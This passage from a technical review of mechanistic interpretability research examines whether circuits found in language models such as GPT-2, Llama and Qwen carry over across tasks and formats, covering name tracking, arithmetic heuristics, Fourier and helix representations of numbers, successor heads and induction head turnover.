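For name tracking in GPT-2 Small, a weak circuit search explains much of the result. The circuit found on prompts that always mention the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") scores 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scores only 0.52. It also beats the dedicated circuits on three-person prompts and on prompts with an extra sentence, though all these circuits are the same size. Because the search on passive sentences missed a much better circuit, a low transfer score between active and passive sentences doesn't show that the model treats them differently.

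The change from names to letters is more convincing, but less so in GPT-2 than it first appears. The GPT-2 circuit that failed on letters came from a mixture of both name orders and scored 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The giver-first circuit, which also comes from ordinary names, scored 0.77. In Qwen, the name circuit falls only 8 points short on letters, while the letter circuit falls 27 points short on names. In Llama, the shortfalls are 14 and 10 points. Letters might need something extra because those prompts end in "Person", a word that has already appeared three times with a letter after it, so induction heads could promote both letters. The researchers didn't test this.

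Some of the successes are also doubtful. Rai's criterion penalises a circuit only for scoring too low, so one that far outscores the model counts as a successful transfer. In Qwen, the circuit from lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, which is as far from the ideal score of 1 as 0.02 is. In Nainani's experiment, a score well above 1 was the sign that the test had gone wrong. Qwen gets only 68% of the two-object prompts right. Wu's team shows that faithfulness becomes erratic when the model only weakly prefers the right answer, because the formula divides by the strength of that preference.

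The eighth object in entity binding is the clearest case of a real difference between circuits, although the largest drop belongs to a pair that Rai's team counts as a one-way transfer. In Qwen, the circuits for the first six objects score between 0.27 and 0.63 on questions about the eighth. These circuits come from six separate searches, so one unlucky search can't explain the low scores. The eighth-object circuit works on all the other positions, so the model probably uses much the same parts throughout the list and additional ones for the last item. The pattern is weaker in Llama, where the other circuits score between 0.52 and 0.85 on the eighth object and the eighth-object circuit scores 0.91.

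## Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In Rai and colleagues' transfer tests, every addition circuit scored well on faithfulness for every version of addition they tried, so addition looks like one of a language model's more general abilities. But faithfulness doesn't show what a circuit computes, and when researchers examined the addition circuit neuron by neuron, they found no single procedure for adding.

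Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Each rule recognises a pattern in the numbers and raises the logits of answers that fit it. On this account, models neither memorise every sum separately nor use a general procedure like the one children learn at school. Children add the last digits, carry if necessary and move one place to the left, which works for numbers of any length.

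### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

The researchers studied Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =" and covered the four basic operations on numbers up to 300. To find the circuit, the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Activation patching located the circuit, using pairs of calculations such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three of these heads served all four operations. They copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the end of the prompt.

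MLPs do most of the remaining computation. Some MLP0 neurons respond to numbers with a particular last digit, much as mod-10 features do. From layer 16 on, a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's state at the last position.

The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96, which the researchers describe as 96% of the model's performance. The score uses the correct answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, so it doesn't measure how many calculations the circuit gets right. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has a logit of 20, the score is still high, even though the model would give the wrong answer.

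The team then patched neurons one at a time. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, preserved most of the circuit's faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons for each operation across the 16 layers that write the answer. About 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, and it shares the rest with other operations.

### Sorting the neurons into types

To work out what a neuron does, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers and used the logit lens to find which answers it promotes. They identified five types of rule from these plots, then wrote an automated test to assign neurons to them.

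| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder | First number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits are in certain places, including the last place | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
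| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Several results | The answer belongs to a small set (division only) | Answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron fits a rule if at least 60% of the prompts that should activate it under that rule are among the prompts that activate it most. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons fit at least one rule.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron has many chances to match. The test includes ranges of several widths, remainders for eleven divisors and many digit patterns, and one neuron can fit several rules. The researchers also defined the types after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the types reflect what people find recognisable.

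### How four rough rules add 36 and 59

The table below shows how imprecise rules can produce an exact answer. The four rules are invented examples of the types in the previous table. Each adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | 85 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 70 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is between 90 and 120 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
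| Result ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

No single rule identifies 95, but 95 is the only number that fits all four. It is still the best fit if we remove one of the ranges or the remainder rule. If we remove the last-digit rule, 92 and 98 fit equally well. A model that worked like this would therefore often still give the right answer after losing a single rule.

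The example omits how the model determines that 36 + 59 ends in 5, which it must do before a neuron can respond to results that end in 5. A neuron could do this by responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but we can't tell from the label "result ends in 5" whether it does.

### Removing the rules

If the rules produce the answers, removing the neurons for one rule should mostly affect the calculations that rule applies to. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, then compared 100 prompts that fit the rule with 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit, dropping by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%.

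In a second experiment, the researchers listed the rules that should apply to each prompt's numbers and answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. So the rules predict which neurons matter for a particular calculation.

The narrow rules are less useful for predicting mistakes. In a sample of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more matching neurons. They should have had fewer if the model failed because it had too few rules for some calculations. The neurons matching the prompts it got wrong did add slightly less in total to the logit of the correct answer.

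To find out when the rules form, the team examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The neurons gradually took on their final roles. On average, neurons already in those roles accounted for 79% of the contribution from all rule-like neurons at the time. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the team saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. However, this evidence comes from a model that is bad at arithmetic. The finished Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right in this format, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama 3 8B.

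### Adding with waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that models represent numbers partly as waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit, while one that repeats every few hundred numbers changes slowly and gives a rough idea of size. The term "Fourier features" comes from Fourier analysis, the standard way to split a signal into waves.

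The main experiments used GPT-2 XL after extra training on adding numbers up to 260, which brought its accuracy to 99.7%. In the middle layers the model's prediction is often within 10 of the right answer, and later layers correct it. For "Put together 15 and 93", where the answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 promotes even numbers, the one in layer 45 promotes numbers ending in 8, and most MLP layers favour numbers near 108. The strongest short waves have periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Adding just the five strongest waves in the final logits gives a peak at 108.

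To test whether the model needs these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the outputs of its attention layers, its MLPs, or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (last digit, odd or even) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this division. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The division isn't complete, though, because the MLPs must also carry some information about the last digit. Removing short waves from the MLPs alone had little effect, but removing them from both attention and the MLPs did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

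Extra training might have given GPT-2 XL a method that ordinary models don't use. However, Zhou's team found similar waves in GPT-J and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, which were given only four worked examples in the prompt. They couldn't examine GPT-4's internals, but all its errors were multiples of 10. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 uses waves, since a model using the school method would also be off by 10 if it failed to carry.

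The waves seem to come from learning ordinary text. GPT-2 Small reached 54% accuracy when the researchers trained it from scratch on addition, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text and kept those fixed.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves into one shape. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. For each number a, they fitted the model's internal vector with nine quantities:

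helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the linear term a moves it along a line. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" replaced GPT-J's vector for a number with a helix fitted to such vectors and measured how much the logit of the right answer recovered. It recovered by 8.34 with the real vector, 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions and 3.09 with a polynomial. The helix therefore keeps most of what GPT-J needs for addition. It did worse than the general-purpose compression on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving equations such as x − 7 = 0, so the model probably represents numbers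 in other ways as well.

If numbers lie on circles, a model can add them by rotation. On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 lies at 216 degrees, the same place as 6, and 59 lies at 324 degrees, the same place as 9. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the circle with a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the sum is 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees, or 95. The model can read this second circle imprecisely, because the first already gives the last digit.

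Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, following earlier work on tiny models trained to add with totals that wrap around, as on a clock face. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

The researchers could not isolate the rotation step in the model, which would have to use something like the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). Finding a helix for the sum doesn't show that the model performs this step. If a model represents all numbers as helices, a correct sum will be a helix however the model calculated it, even by looking up pairs of digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several. The sum's helix also matters less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

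### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same neurons in different ways. Suppose a neuron reads the wave with a period of 10 at the position of a + b and is active only near its peak. On a plot of number pairs, it would look like a neuron for results with a certain last digit. A neuron that reads the longest wave would look like one for a range of results. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real values with the modelled ones kept about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that the model uses waves, but consider this a partial account because many kinds of rule rely on them.

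The Clock and heuristics accounts disagree mainly about whether one operation combines the two numbers. In the Clock account, rotation is a single operation that works for any pair, while the heuristics account has no such operation. The evidence doesn't settle this. Experiments on the Clock account haven't shown the rotation, and experiments on the heuristics account mostly test neurons that may act after the numbers have been combined.

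In GPT-J, for example, the heuristics analysis covers neurons from layer 17 onwards, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find that the model computes the sum in layers 14 to 18. If they are right, most of the neurons sorted into rules convert a finished sum into an answer. Removing the neurons for results between 150 and 180 would then make the model worse at calculations with those results, as Nikankin's team found, even if an earlier step had computed the sum by a single general method.

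Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for months, which also suggests that the combining step is more unified than the neurons that write the answer. But the activity of the 28 neurons could still come from a set of rules for pairs of digits, and testing this directly would require examining what each neuron does to both inputs.

### A rule for 6 and 9 in unrelated text

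Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that trains more interpretable components to imitate a model's MLPs, then traces how these components affect each other on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, including how it combines two numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises that paper's account of arithmetic as two pathways, one for rough size and one for fine detail, which is close to the division between long and short waves.

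Some of the fine detail comes from lookup features. According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one such feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It is active for "36 + 59 =", and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in values in a spreadsheet. Working out a citation's year can require addition. If a journal published one volume a year starting in 1960, volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

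A rule like this covers only one pair of digits but applies across prompts. There are 55 pairs of digits if order doesn't matter, so 55 such rules would give the last digit of any sum of two numbers. The model would have memorised a table, but it could apply that table to numbers it had never seen together.

The evidence for this reuse is still thin because it concerns one feature in one model, and that feature belongs to components trained to imitate the model. Testing more digit pairs in more kinds of text would show whether the table is complete and whether the model uses all of it outside plain sums.

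### Sums written in words

Calculations in a different format are a harder test, because the model has to recognise the numbers before any rule about digits can apply. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, each with two or three digits, and the prompt included one solved example in the same format.

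The researchers also looked for the neurons each model used in each format. For every problem, they made a second version with the signs reversed, such as "44 − 22 =" for "44 + 22 =". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original over its answer to the reversed version. Because the method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, it can find the neurons the model relied on. The circuit for a format is the 1% of MLP neurons at the end of the prompt with the highest estimated contributions. Neuron overlap is calculated like edge overlap, but with neurons instead of edges.

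| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the digit circuit. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so the circuits share many more neurons than expected by chance, but most of each circuit is different. Models with more overlap also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). The correlation in Italian was 0.47, not statistically significant with only 13 models.

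The same relationship holds for individual problems. De Varda's team measured how strongly each problem written in words engaged the digit circuit. Answers were almost always wrong when engagement was weak, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it was strong. Weak engagement is the more reliable predictor partly because most answers to problems in words are wrong anyway. But accuracy close to zero is well below the typical 36% for English, so weak engagement does add information.

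This could be only a correlation, so the researchers also copied the digit circuit's activations from each problem into its reversed version. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit's engagement explained about as much of the variation in English accuracy as the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.0% against 11.9%). Uncertainty was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian.

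The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with samples in which 80% of the answers were correct in every format. The circuit from each format, not just the digit circuit, then predicted success in every other format. This suggests that the formats use a common core to different degrees. The analysis doesn't show what the core computes, and the researchers make no claim about it.

### Symbols, word problems and code

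The format of a calculation can also change while its numbers stay in a familiar form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita compared plain symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They chose these models because each represents every number up to 999 as a single token, so the numbers in the word problems were probably written as digits.

For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers as Nikankin and colleagues had done, then selected those that ranked highly in all three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping only these shared neurons in the late MLPs preserved most of the model's faithfulness, and removing them destroyed it. Keeping or removing random sets of the same size had neither effect.

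Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because it uses a different circuit.

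This is good evidence that the neurons can write the right answer in either format, but weaker evidence that they calculate it in the same way. The copied activations come from layers where the model is already writing its answer, so the experiment may only transfer a finished answer from one run to the other. The model could have combined the numbers differently for each format in earlier layers.

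The rules match less well across formats than the neurons do. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had the same set of rule types in all three formats. The share was 54% for addition but between 20% and 25% for the other operations. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between a neuron's rule types in any two formats. Since one neuron can fit several rules and the 60% threshold is arbitrary, some mismatches may come from neurons that barely passed in one format and barely failed in another.

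### Why "one" is easier to count from than to add

Models typically lose more than half their accuracy on arithmetic when the digits are replaced with English words. Successor heads handle this change much better. After "1", they make both "2" and "two" more likely, and the probe that Gould and colleagues trained on numerals also worked on number words.

This comparison favours successor heads, though, because the number words in Gould's lists are mostly short. A word like "seven" is a single token, so MLP0 can give the head all the information it needs. A number like "forty-four" usually takes several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can add. Arithmetic in words might fail at this earlier step even if the addition neurons would work on both formats. Counting also depends partly on format, since Lan and colleagues' numeral circuit in GPT-2 Small transferred poorly to number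 words.

A fairer comparison would use sums of small numbers, such as "seven plus one" and "7 + 1". Every number would be a single token, and a successor head could in principle answer both. De Varda's problems can't provide this comparison because they all use numbers with at least two digits. If models solved both versions with the same neurons, the trouble with longer numbers would probably come from reading them. If accuracy still fell sharply when the sums were written in words, the rules for adding would be tied to digits in a way that successor heads are not.

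## Why some mechanisms carry over and others do not

Successor heads differ from addition circuits in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference makes them more general. A successor head is a single component that reads one item at a time. It uses a representation that several lists share, makes predictions that are often useful in ordinary text, and does other jobs too. Researchers can find it from a model's weights alone. Any of these differences could explain why successor heads carry over, but each explanation fits at least one case badly.

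### The size of the claim

The claim that head 9.1 raises the logit of the next item concerns only one matrix, so it can carry over more easily than Wang and colleagues' account of name tracking, which covers 26 heads in seven groups and the connections between them. If each group independently had a 90% chance of doing the same job in a new setting, all seven would do so only 48% of the time. The claim about head 9.1 leaves out how the head finds the right item and what later layers do with its output, which are the parts that vary most between prompts.

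Name tracking in the Pythia models is a difficult case. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tested whether the steps of the circuit stayed the same during training. It checked three links: from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the answer, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, it divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could act there.

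The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed steady once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even though individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the description of the circuit's steps still held.

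The steps carry over partly because they are described in little detail. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though the larger models do. Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 Small on this task but help the Pythia models. In Pythia, both names already have high logits when these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the name that appears more often. An account as detailed as the one for GPT-2 Small would have been wrong on both points, so the amount of detail in a claim may matter more than the number of parts it covers. The evidence also comes from one task in one model family, and with a score of 50%, a second method could be operating alongside the first.

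### Heads that lose their job

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found similar turnover among induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu tested every head at each of up to ten checkpoints per model. A head passed if it attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token more than 50 times as strongly as to other positions. The overlap between the heads in the first and final circuits was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

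These circuits end up with only three or four heads, so a single head changes the overlap a lot. In OLMo no head dropped out, but a circuit that grows from one head to three has an overlap of only a third. The other two models lost strong heads. OLMoE's two best induction heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less.

Some of the heads that stopped passing the induction test became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of the text, regardless of what that token is. All three of the Pythia heads that stopped passing did this, and removing them at the end of training did not make the model worse at copying. The two strongest in OLMoE became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. Removing one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop on a test where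 the models get only 4% or 5% right. Removing an OLMoE head that had never passed the induction test lowered accuracy about as much.

A test that looks for the induction pattern can miss heads that copying depends on. Calling a head an induction head is also a claim about one model at one point in its training. Xu had only one training run per model, so different heads might well stop being induction heads in a second run.

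### Counting the inputs

Gould and colleagues defined successor heads using short lists with a total of 294 items, before spelling variants. The items are 200 numerals, 20 number words, 10 ordinal words, 26 letters, and the weekdays and months with their abbreviations. Four of them (200, "twenty", "tenth" and "Z") have no successor in their list, which leaves 290 pairs of an item and its successor. A model could store all of these pairs, and a researcher can check every one.

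There are a million possible inputs when adding two numbers from 0 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers only up to 300, which still gives about 90,000 inputs for each operation. A collection of narrow rules will miss more cases when there are that many inputs, and researchers are more likely to notice the misses.

Whether a mechanism carries over depends less on how many possible inputs there are than on whether one simple operation covers them. Copying has many more possible inputs than addition, but induction heads handle almost all of them because they apply the same comparison to every token. To add, the model has to combine two numbers, and the right digit in one place can depend on a carry from another.

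*Circuit stability* is an attempt to measure whether a model uses one method over a whole input space. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, first divides a task into subtasks, such as sums of different lengths. For each subtask, every edge e in the model gets a number:

c(e) = average change in the performance measure when e is ablated

This list of numbers is a "soft circuit", which scores every edge instead of keeping some and discarding the rest. Sun compares the soft circuits of two subtasks with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the edges have the same order of importance in both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model is stable on a task if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, the average correlation between pairs of subtasks is above a chosen threshold.

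Sun tested addition in Google's Gemma-2-2B on 64 subtasks, one for each pair of number lengths from one to eight digits. At a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five groups, depending mainly on which number was longer and by how much. Sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number formed separate groups, though the order doesn't affect the answer. Swapping the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. This is good evidence that Gemma handles a + b and b + a differently.

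However, the number of groups depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one group, and as the threshold approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own group. Sun ranks all of the model's roughly 79,000 edges. Most of them presumably have almost no effect on any sum, so noise in their ranking could lower the correlation.

The second case study tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on expressions built from "True", "False" and logical operators. If the only operator is "not", brackets never change the answer. Adding them still lowered phi-1.5's performance by 40%, and the circuits with and without brackets differed. When the expressions also contain "and", brackets can change the answer: "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits also differed here, but performance held up. Different circuits were therefore a sign of failure in the first case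 and appropriate in the second, and a researcher has to know the logic of the task to distinguish the two. That limits how well circuit stability can predict generality on a task nobody yet understands.

In the third study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Letting the models write out their reasoning raised accuracy and stability. But Sun split these prompts into five groups at random rather than by kind of problem, so, as Sun points out, the comparison between groups mostly measures how much the circuit varies from sample to sample.

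### One code for several lists

Several lists share a position code, so a successor head can learn a step once and reuse it instead of storing all 290 steps separately. This is why a single matrix can work for numerals, number words and most months.

In Gould's experiments, the researchers combined the position parts of the Roman numerals I to XII with other lists. The results were correct except for I, V and X, which the model treats as letters. V is the 22nd letter, and its position part gave "22" in the list of numerals. In shorter lists, it gave "second", "Tuesday" and "February", whose position, 2, is the last digit of 22. In informal tests, words outside any list also gave positions, such as 3 for "triangle" and 7 for "week".

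Addition is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because it also uses shared codes. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same number features for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours, yet models do far worse on sums written in words. Weekdays also fit the explanation poorly, since successor heads increment them even though editing their mod-10 features has no effect. A shared code seems to make a general mechanism easier for the model to form, but it does not ensure that one forms, and it helps only with inputs the model has already converted into the code.

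### What ordinary text rewards

A model might learn a mechanism thoroughly if the mechanism often helps it predict text. Copying a name or phrase that has already appeared helps in almost any document, and producing the next item in a sequence helps with numbered lists, dates and page numbers.

The Pythia models provide some evidence for this, because they all trained on the same text. Models of very different sizes learned each of four tasks after a similar number of tokens, and beyond a certain size larger models were no faster. On name tracking, models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned roughly as fast as the one with 160 million. The researchers connect this to the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory in which models learn skills in order of how often they are useful. If that theory is right, the training text largely determines when models learn each skill.

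Xu's study covers two collections of text. Pythia 1B had at least three induction heads after about 6 billion tokens, OLMoE after 20 billion and OLMo after 23 billion, in each case within about the first 2% of training. The first public OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed earlier. Training pressure could also explain why heads change while abilities remain, because training on the text keeps rewarding correct copying, whichever head does it.

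Subject-verb agreement is the hardest case for the frequency explanation. English text requires it constantly, so if frequency were enough, agreement should have one of the most general mechanisms in any model. Yet Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 Small's agreement circuits fell into two groups of sentence templates with almost no edges in common. This isn't conclusive, because different edges can carry out the same computation. But there is no obvious reason why frequent rewards should produce one mechanism, since each common sentence pattern might occur often enough to support its own rule. Frequency probably explains when an ability appears better than how general its mechanism is. Testing the explanation properly would also require counting how often ordinary text rewards each behaviour. The comparison of Pythia models has no such counts, only an inference from the shared data.

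### Parts that serve several tasks

A mechanism may also carry over because the model uses its parts for many things. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared name tracking in GPT-2 Medium with a task called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt gives one worked example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

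The circuits for name tracking and Colored Objects each consist of the top 2% of heads for that task, ranked by path patching. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. In name tracking, the repetition identifies the name to avoid, and in Colored Objects it identifies the object whose colour is the answer. The main difference is that name tracking uses three S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover, while Colored Objects uses three heads that bring information from the question to the end of the prompt.

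GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When they forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

Part of that gain was inevitable, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and redirecting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the name movers is better evidence that these heads do the same job with colours as with names. After the change, they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the account of name tracking predicts.

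A part could also appear in two circuits because the model needs it for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) designed two measures to separate these cases and applied them to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name tracking, a multiple-choice task that involves copying colours, and two sets of science questions.

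For each prompt, they took the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear for at least half of the prompts. They then calculated:

consistency = average share of each prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated − average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is ablated

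They used two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which estimates each component's effect in a different way.

| Unit of the circuit | Search method | Median consistency | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Whole heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

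Circuits made of whole components recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating one task's circuit damages other tasks about as much as that task. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks but hardly recur between prompts. The search method also strongly affects which circuit is found. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

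Most of the shared components are MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Of the other three, all heads, one was an attention sink. Removing a whole MLP is likely to damage any task, so the small specificity gap is weak evidence about heads. Merullo's 78% counts only heads, and the repair experiment tested what some of them do, so Li and Subramani's objection is weaker against that result than against overlap figures alone.

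Addition was the exception among the six tasks. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Addition seems to have more dedicated parts than the other tasks, as we would expect if shared parts made a mechanism general.

Neither consistency nor specificity predicts how well a mechanism will carry over. Consistency measures whether the same components recur on prompts from one task, so it can be high even if the circuit fails when the wording changes. Specificity is closer to the opposite of generality, because a copying head that helps with every task would lower it. Li and Subramani leave open whether high consistency on one task predicts success on related ones.

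The greater-than circuit generalizes across prompts but shares few components with circuits for unrelated tasks, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that reuse makes mechanisms general. Of its 18 components in GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found only 4 in the Colored Objects circuit and 3 in the name-tracking circuit. Yet in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues' circuit carried over well from prompts about wars to prompts about prices. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautiously concludes that researchers should presume neither reuse nor failure in a new setting.

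### Mechanisms that are easy to find

The list of general mechanisms could also reflect where researchers looked. Successor heads, induction heads and copy suppression heads can each be described briefly in terms of tokens, and researchers can check that description on hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. A mechanism spread over many neurons might be just as general but much harder to describe.

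The Pythia study scored only attention heads. MLPs matter a great deal for the greater-than task, but the researchers left them out because they considered the general behaviour of those MLPs poorly understood. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may show different trends.

The contrast with arithmetic may come partly from the unit of description. Researchers described successor heads at the level of whole attention heads, and addition at the level of thousands of neurons. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits recur very little from prompt to prompt on most tasks, not only addition. If researchers described name tracking neuron by neuron, they might also call it a collection of narrow rules. Conversely, de Varda and colleagues found evidence that arithmetic in different formats shares a common core, which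 a catalogue of individual neurons could easily miss.

This explanation fits retrieval heads worst. No table of token pairs can define them, yet Wu, Wang and colleagues found them in all eleven models they scored. Selection also can't explain why the successor heads in the larger Pythia models passed the Roman-numeral test, because that test wasn't used to select them.
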